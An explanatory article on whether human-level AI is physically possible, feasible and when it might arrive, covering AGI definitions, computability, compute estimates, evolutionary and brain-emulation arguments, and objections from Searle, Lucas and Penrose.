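# Whether human-level AI is physically possible, and how long it might take to build

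## Three separate questions: possible, feasible and when

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, such as reading, planning and learning new skills, about as well as people do them. Researchers have pursued such a machine since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and it is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

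Arguments about human-level AI often run three claims together:

1. It is physically possible: no law of nature rules it out, whether or not anyone knows how to build it.
2. It is feasible: people could build it with materials, energy, money and knowledge that they could obtain.
3. People will build it by some particular date.

Someone who argues that machines will match the brain within twenty years because the brain is a physical system has defended the first claim, that human-level AI is possible, but only asserted the third, about when it will arrive. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, so a consistent person can't be more confident in a later claim than in an earlier one. A proof of impossibility would refute all three claims and a working machine would confirm them, but almost all of the debate is about what lies between those two cases.

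Perfect chess is possible but not feasible, at least for now. The game is finite, so a computer could in principle work backwards from every checkmate and label each legal position a win, a loss or a draw. But there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that processed a billion billion of them every second would need about a billion times the present age of the universe. Somebody may still find a shortcut, as computer scientists did for draughts in 2007, when they solved the game with a proof that skipped nearly all of the positions. Feasibility, unlike physical possibility, depends on what people know and can find out.

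The Channel Tunnel opened years after it became feasible to build. In the early 1880s engineers bored more than a mile of trial tunnel from each coast before the British government, worried about invasion, halted the English side. The Victorians might not have been able to ventilate a finished railway tunnel anyway. By the time a second attempt began in 1974, there was little doubt about the engineering, but Britain cancelled the project the next year because of its cost, and the tunnel didn't open until 1994.

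Human-level AI could likewise exist before anyone uses it. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, argues that a machine should count as AGI once it has demonstrated the required tasks, whether or not anyone uses it, because legal, ethical and social obstacles can delay the use of a system that is technically ready.

### Definitions of human-level AI

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically do. As Morris and colleagues point out, that leaves open which tasks and which people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median person and most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and adapts the tests psychologists give to people, with equal weight on ten areas from mathematics to long-term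 memory. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and would report a separate result for each of ten mental faculties so that strong reasoning can't hide a weak memory.

Legg has since split AGI into two levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg proposes a two-part test for AGI: the system passes all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings spend months looking for a weak point and fail to find one. Demis Hassabis, also a DeepMind co-founder, sets a test closer to full AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon':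 AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes this "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it could derive general relativity knowing only the science of 1911.

Other definitions are economic. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier suggested an "employment test" based on the jobs people hold, which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks among the more demanding proposals. Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on results but object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear price, and that a machine earns nothing until somebody deploys it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "human-level" from "economy-level" AI. One educated adult can't do most of the jobs in an economy, so neither could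 a machine that matched that adult.

Definitions also differ on whether human-level AI must be able to do physical work. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, mentioned in a comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee with the machine it finds there. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch. Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it. Tom Davidson's definition, quoted in the blog post *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), adds a condition on price. It requires programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

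| Definition | Possible? | Feasible? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI: what most people can do | Any ordinary adult is an example of the performance | Needs breadth with no weak spots, but no genius | Earliest of these |
| Full AGI: the whole human range | Examples exist, spread over many people | Needs the rarest abilities as well, in one system | Three to six years after minimal AGI, on Legg's estimate |
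| Most paid work | People already do it | Needs reliability across thousands of trades | Could wait on employers and the law, if only real use counts |
| Physical work included | Human bodies are an example | Adds hands, sensors and a portable power supply | No sooner than capable robots |
| No dearer than a person | Unchanged | Fails if running costs stay above a wage | After the first expensive version |

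Full AGI would combine abilities that no single person has had. No one has both derived general relativity and written the *Eroica*, for example, so the existence of people is direct evidence only that each ability is possible separately. This matters little for whether full AGI is possible, since several machines could presumably be combined into one system, but engineers would have to build something with a wider range of abilities than any one person has.

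These choices have already led people to opposite verdicts on the same technology, even though they disagreed little about what it could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that the large language models of the day, programs that learn to predict text, were already AGI because they could take on tasks nobody had directly trained them for. Morris and colleagues placed the same generation of models on the lowest of their five levels of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4, one of those models, 27% on a scale where 100% is AGI.

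The dispute over what counts as AGI resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test. Legg called such announcements premature. The new DeepMind Institute, of which he is a director, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accuses Legg of changing his standard, because beating "typical human performance" is a much lower bar than the one the two of them had discussed in public a year before. Any forecast of AGI therefore needs to state its definition, including Legg's own estimate for minimal AGI, which began at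 a 50% chance by 2028 and has since risen.

### Performance and experience

Human-level AI, as defined at the start, concerns only performance. A machine that could do everything a competent adult can do would qualify whether or not it had conscious experiences. This differs from what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind and understand.

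Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superintelligence, which is intelligence well beyond the human level, or something else, such as machine consciousness. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition on practical grounds, because scientists have no agreed method for establishing whether a machine has it. If the definition required consciousness, nobody could tell whether a given machine met it, or check a prediction of when one would.

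### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Much of the argument over whether human-level AI is possible concerns what computers can do in principle. The standard tool for studying that question is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

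A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only a few rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve). Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other machine by reading that machine's rule table from its own tape. An ordinary laptop is in effect a universal machine with a limited tape.

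A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it. Not every problem is computable; for example, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person with unlimited paper and time could work out by following a fixed step-by-step procedure. It has no strict proof because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. The main evidence for it is that several mathematicians started from quite different definitions and arrived at the same set of computable functions.

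The original Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can compute with a pencil and a rule book. People often confuse it with a separate, stronger claim, sometimes called the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a computer can simulate anything in nature. If physicists found a natural process whose behaviour no program could reproduce, the original thesis would be unaffected. Genewein and colleagues assume a version of the stronger claim, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call it widely accepted though not undisputed, and cite the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on new and possibly incomputable physics.

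The original thesis doesn't show that a computer can do what a brain does, since a brain may not be following a procedure at all. The stronger claim does imply that a computer could simulate a brain, given enough time and memory. But human-level AI could be possible even if the stronger claim is false. A program might match people's performance without simulating a brain, or engineers might build a device that used the same exotic physics as the brain.

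A problem can also be computable but impractical to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square. For a problem of size 100, the square is 10,000, while exponential growth such as 2¹⁰⁰ gives about 10³⁰. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is incomputable, so no computer can run it. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Programs can approximate it, and they do better with more computing, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. People also fall far short of AIXI, so its incomputability doesn't prevent computers from matching them.

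### Units of computation, and training against running

Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two differ as litres differ from litres per second, and confusing them can make an estimate badly wrong. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is typical of recent AI hardware, performs about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

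Quantities in this subject vary so widely that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10¹⁸ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10¹⁵, a factor of a thousand. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and software efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. By this estimate, effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it, grows by one order of magnitude a year.

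A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce it. Running the model means feeding it new input with the parameters fixed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes or generates.

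Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip would need 190 years to do this, or ten thousand of them would need a week, if they never idled. Running the trained model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a single chip could in theory process 5,000 tokens a second.

Somebody has to pay for training before the machine exists, while the running cost determines whether it can compete with a person's wage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. This extrapolation may well fail, but if it held even roughly, a machine that met Legg's definition at a prohibitive price would meet Davidson's within a decade or so.

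### Which evidence bears on which question

Arguments from principle are about whether human-level AI is possible. The best known is an existence proof, an argument that something can be done because an example of it already exists. Here the example is the human brain. Critics argue from logic, physics and philosophy that computers in particular must fall short. Neither kind of argument can establish when human-level AI might be built.

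Measurements of the brain and the physical limits on computing help answer whether human-level AI is possible. They are more useful for judging whether it is feasible, because they can be used to estimate how many operations and how much energy a machine might need. They can't be used to predict whether anyone will find the right program. Historical cases such as powered flight show how large the gaps between possibility, feasibility and arrival have been for other machines, and how well experts at the time judged each. These cases are limited as evidence because someone has to choose them, and people remember the sceptics who were wrong better than the ones who were right.

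Past forecasts that have been checked against outcomes are evidence almost entirely about timing, and they indicate how much weight to give new forecasts from similar people. Current models are the most direct evidence on feasibility, since each one shows what a known method and budget can already achieve. Surveys of expert opinion cover both feasibility and timing, and their results change depending on how the question defines human-level AI.

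## The argument from the existence of human intelligence

Human beings have human-level intelligence, and human beings are physical things. Many people conclude that a machine could have it too. Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce human intelligence.
2. People could, without breaking any law of nature, make something that reproduces those processes or their useful results.
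3. So human-level AI is physically possible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Copying the brain would satisfy the second premise, but so would getting the same results some other way, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" because answering it from the ordinary use of those words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a computer could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator would often mistake it for a person. He accepted that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, doesn't jump between sharply separate states, but he thought an interrogator who saw only typed answers couldn't exploit the difference. He suggested building something like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than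 copying an adult brain.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that one universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. He also described a quantum computer that could do this for systems that obey quantum theory. (An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.) In a 2012 essay, "Creative Blocks", he argued from this principle that because the brain is a physical object, some program must be able to do what it does. The principle makes the second premise more specific by allowing the artefact to be a computer, but the existence argument doesn't depend on it.

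### Chalmers's emulation and evolution arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into two separate arguments about what people will actually build. The emulation argument given by Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated brain would be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

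Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Emulating a machine means simulating its inner workings in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and he counts a disaster, a lack of interest and a deliberate ban among the things that might prevent AI.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the second step. A computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things. The first reason supports only the claim that simulating a brain is possible in principle, since simulating every molecule in it might need more computing than anyone will ever have. The "before long" part of the step therefore depends on the second reason.

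Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without foresight. The evolution argument holds that engineers, who can plan ahead, should therefore be able to do the same, and much faster.

Both arguments reach a stronger conclusion than the existence argument, so they need evidence about how difficult human-level AI is to build. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He expected the main obstacle to be finding the right algorithms.

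### Dualism and the first premise

Dualists hold that at least part of the mind isn't physical. Many kinds of dualism are compatible with the argument. Epiphenomenalism, for example, holds that conscious experience is something beyond the brain's physical activity but has no effect on it, so physical processes still account for everything a person says and does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but still defends the emulation argument.

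To block the argument, a dualist needs a view closer to Descartes's, in which a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. On this view, some brain cells must fire, or fail to fire, when physical causes alone would have produced a different result. The dualist also has to explain why strokes, alcohol and anaesthetics alter people's thinking so reliably. A common answer is that the brain is like a radio, and that damaging a radio spoils the broadcast but doesn't show that the radio composed it. But engineers can detect the signal a radio receives, and nobody has found neurons responding to a signal from outside physics.

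That search has been far from complete. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded individual pulses from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Chalmers concludes that the evidence favours the view that the brain is mechanical but does not entirely settle the matter.

To rule out human-level AI, even a Cartesian dualist must also claim that people could neither create nor imitate the nonphysical part of the mind. Turing considered a religious form of this objection, that God gives souls to people but not to machines. He replied that an all-powerful God could presumably give a soul to a machine.

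### The Chinese room, simulation and biological material

In 1980, John Searle published the best-known argument against thinking computers. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses the rules to match the shapes to other shapes and passes those back, and they are excellent answers. Searle would still not understand Chinese, and a computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacked. He concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

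Many AI researchers replied that the man is only one component and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Whoever is right, Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers are excellent. His argument therefore can't count against human-level AI, which depends only on performance. A critic might add that a machine without understanding would eventually make mistakes that a person wouldn't. That may be true of some machines, but it would have to be tested, and the Chinese room argument doesn't support it.

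Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But much of what people want from intelligence is information, and a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one. A program that simulated a mathematician writing out a proof would produce a proof. The program would need a robot to do physical work.

Ned Block's 1981 objection also assumes a machine that performs well. Block imagined one that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next line. It would talk like a person, yet few people would call it intelligent. However, nobody could build it. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, a thousand-word conversation would need a table with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers deals with both Searle's and Block's objections by measuring intelligence entirely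 by behaviour, on the grounds that machines with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Searle accepted that a machine could think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and held that an artefact with the same causal powers could have a mind. He objected to the idea that the right program is enough to produce a mind, whatever it runs on. Others have since tied consciousness more closely to biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that it may depend on being alive.

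Living material would matter to performance only if neurons had some effect on one another that no artificial part could match. In his 1980 reply to Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a test case in which surgeons replace a patient's brain cells one at a time with electronic parts. Each part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old cell did. The muscles still receive the same signals, so the patient keeps talking as before. Searle later allowed that conscious experience might fade during such an operation while the behaviour stayed the same.

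Those effects are more complicated than a wiring diagram shows. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* in which researchers measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. An artificial neuron might therefore have to reproduce a lot of chemistry. This would make the engineering harder, but apart from some speculative proposals about quantum physics, nobody has identified an effect that engineers couldn't reproduce.

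If intelligence did require some special property of biological material, engineers could in principle build with that material. No known law of nature prevents a laboratory from assembling a brain out of the same kinds of molecules as a human one. It wouldn't have to be an exact copy, since people's brains differ in detail and still work. An objection from biology therefore can't easily rule out every kind of machine, even if it rules out a particular kind.

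### Why existence does not show ease

Deutsch was sure in his 2012 essay that human-level AI is possible, but he also wrote that six decades of research had brought it no closer, because nobody understood how people create new explanations. These opinions are consistent, because an existence proof shows that something can happen but not how many failures came before the success.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, applied this point to the evolution argument. They compared two hypotheses. On the first, workable designs for intelligence are plentiful, brains improve by small steps, and most planets with life eventually produce something like people. On the second, such designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces them. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it. This is a selection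 effect, because nobody is around to observe the planets where evolution failed. Human existence still proves that intelligence is possible, since one success is enough, but it may be almost no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to produce.

The word "may" is necessary because philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

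- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Your room number was certain to be 10 or lower given heads, but had only a 1% chance of being so given tails. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. Your low room number cancels this exactly, and heads and tails come out equally likely.

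Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, human existence doesn't favour either hypothesis about evolution. Under the self-indication assumption, it favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any contrary evidence that biologists could realistically find. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion about biology based on so little biological evidence, so they also look for evidence that would count under the self-sampling assumption alone.

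#### Intelligence in separate lineages

The best evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from intelligence outside the human line, because human observers could have existed without it. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The human line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution thus got from simple nerves to complex learning several times, which makes it hard to believe that this step needed extraordinary luck.

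There are several gaps in this evidence:

- An octopus brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human abilities, just as a chess program can't easily be turned to other tasks.
- All of these animals inherited a nervous system from their common ancestor, and perhaps some less obvious advantage too. If the luck came before that ancestor, the separate lineages would all have shared it. Shulman and Bostrom treat the nervous system as having evolved only once, although Leonid Moroz and some other biologists think that comb jellies evolved neurons independently.
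- None of the other lineages reached the human level. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, since the first species to get there may take over the planet and leave no room for a second.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence required a series of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out that if there were *n* hard steps, then among planets where intelligence evolves, the proportion where it does so within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is *fⁿ*. People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, intelligence would evolve at least as early on 0.8⁷, or 21%, of these planets, so Earth would not be very unusual. With a hundred steps, the proportion would be about two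 in ten billion.

There were therefore probably few hard steps, and on this model almost certainly no more than one in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. But the model does not limit how hard any single step was, and Carter himself took the late arrival of humans as a sign that intelligent life is rare.

#### Repeating evolution on a computer

A programmer could also try to repeat evolution by varying and selecting simulated creatures. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take by assuming 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, evolving over a billion years. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is enough for a very simple model, simulating all of this in one year would take 10³⁷ FLOP/s. Their estimates range from 10³¹ FLOP/s for cruder neuron models to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for finer ones. A million AI chips running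 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each provide 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. They wouldn't need to reinvent metabolism, and they could select for intelligence alone, whereas much of natural selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the reduction in work, which might be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolution argument but doesn't defeat it. Under the self-sampling assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways that could be true. Applying the argument to human-level AI also requires assuming that engineers can solve a problem that evolution can solve, which evolutionary history can't establish.

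### How far brain emulation has got

Brain emulation is the most literal way to carry out the second premise. Zanichelli and colleagues define "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. For them, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

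The table gives the state of the work by species. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | Crawling, and steering towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, map still being checked in 2025 | Eye control, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
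| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Parts of feeding, grooming, vision and walking |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in cortical circuits, with most of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | No behaviour; large runs have only tested hardware |

Biologists published the roundworm's connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system, in 1986 after fifteen years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Real worms also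 learn, sleep and search for mates, and nobody has yet emulated the whole animal, forty years after its connectome was published. This is largely because the wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect one another or what their chemical signals do.

**The fruit fly.** In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a much simpler model of a much larger brain. It had over 127,000 neurons with identical electrical properties, and about 50 million synapses from the connectome of a female fly. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers tuned a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would drive a neuron that extends its feeding tube. They then tested the model on 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct. So a fly's wiring does account for much of its behaviour,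 at least for simple reflexes. Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that wiring matters more in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where much more depends on learning.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a model of 139,255 fly neurons into a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The model can't form memories because its connections never change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The same article reports 91% "behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly, but that figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier tests, which didn't involve a body.

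A map of a male fly followed in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code didn't realistically link sensation to movement through the connectome. For instance, the fly that played *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single song and couldn't play others.

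*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) tested how much lifelike behaviour proves about a brain model. The experiment attached a model of the roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. This combination is biologically meaningless, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is faithful. The result also supports the less literal reading of the second premise, because training produced fly-like walking without a model of the fly's brain.

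Better tests examine the model's internal activity. In November, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a virtual fly with neurons in the nerve-cord map linked to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that when the researchers prompted the fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry steering signals down from the brain showed patterns like those in live flies. Activating those neurons artificially made the virtual fly turn.

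The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They had to infer most of the wiring because nobody has traced it for a whole mouse cortex. The largest human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully checked 104 of them by the time of the 2025 report.

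Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Physical limits may prevent researchers from ever recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal, so modellers would have to work out how the cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even for a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend using worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs, and using the results to guide and justify the much larger spending on a mammal.

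## Arguments that computers cannot reach human intelligence

A brain could be entirely physical and still do something no computer can. Critics have tried to show this by appealing to a theorem in logic, quantum physics, the behaviour of complex systems and the theory of how much computation problems require. These four arguments are about what machines can do, whereas Searle's Chinese room is about whether they understand. Faster or cheaper chips wouldn't refute any of the four.

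### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never lead to both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic is incomplete, because some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. (The theorem applies only if a computer could list the axioms, as it could for any system that mathematicians use in practice.)

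Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic, and that result would contradict G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

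The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that a mind can't be a machine:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it can't produce as true.
3. People can see that this G is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

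The argument depends on the third step, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the gap in it a year before Lucas published. People can see that G is true *if* the system is consistent, but the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. If the system fully describes that person's reasoning, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a person who was a machine could not prove it either. A person can be confident that their reasoning is consistent and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he considered evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

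Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine could prove that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. But a program can also withdraw its mistakes. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Lucas thought that a self-correcting machine would still have its own G. But a person could not know that this G is true without knowing that the machine's corrections eventually remove every contradiction, which is the same premise that was missing before.

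C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can point this out, but nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

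Turing's theorem about programs that never stop is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to computers. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it also raises questions about truth. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and used Turing's theorem for the version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Penrose's version starts by numbering all the programs that take one whole number as input. Suppose that a procedure A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program will run for ever. Given a program's number and an input, A stops only when it has established that the program never stops on that input. If the same number is always used for both the program and the input, A becomes a program with a single input, so it is somewhere in the list, say at position *k*. Running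 program *k* on the input *k* is then the same as using A to test whether that same run goes on for ever. If the run stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which can't happen if A is sound, meaning that its results are always correct. The run therefore goes on for ever, and A can never establish this, although anyone who follows the reasoning can.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't rely on any procedure that they could know to be sound. They might still rely on a slightly unsound procedure, or on a sound one too complicated for anybody to verify. Penrose found both possibilities implausible and offered a further argument against them. In a 1995 review, Chalmers argued that this argument wrongly assumes that reasoners can know they are sound. Given a few modest assumptions about reasoning, a reasoner's belief that it is sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not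 the reasoner is a machine.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on how well computers perform. To beat a real AI model by Lucas's method, somebody would have to turn its billions of parameters into a formal system and write out the matching G. Mathematicians spend their time finding ordinary proofs, and AI now finds those too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow did not imagine in 2022 that AI models would be finding proofs themselves within five years (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). One of Fortnow's examples is a computer-generated formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

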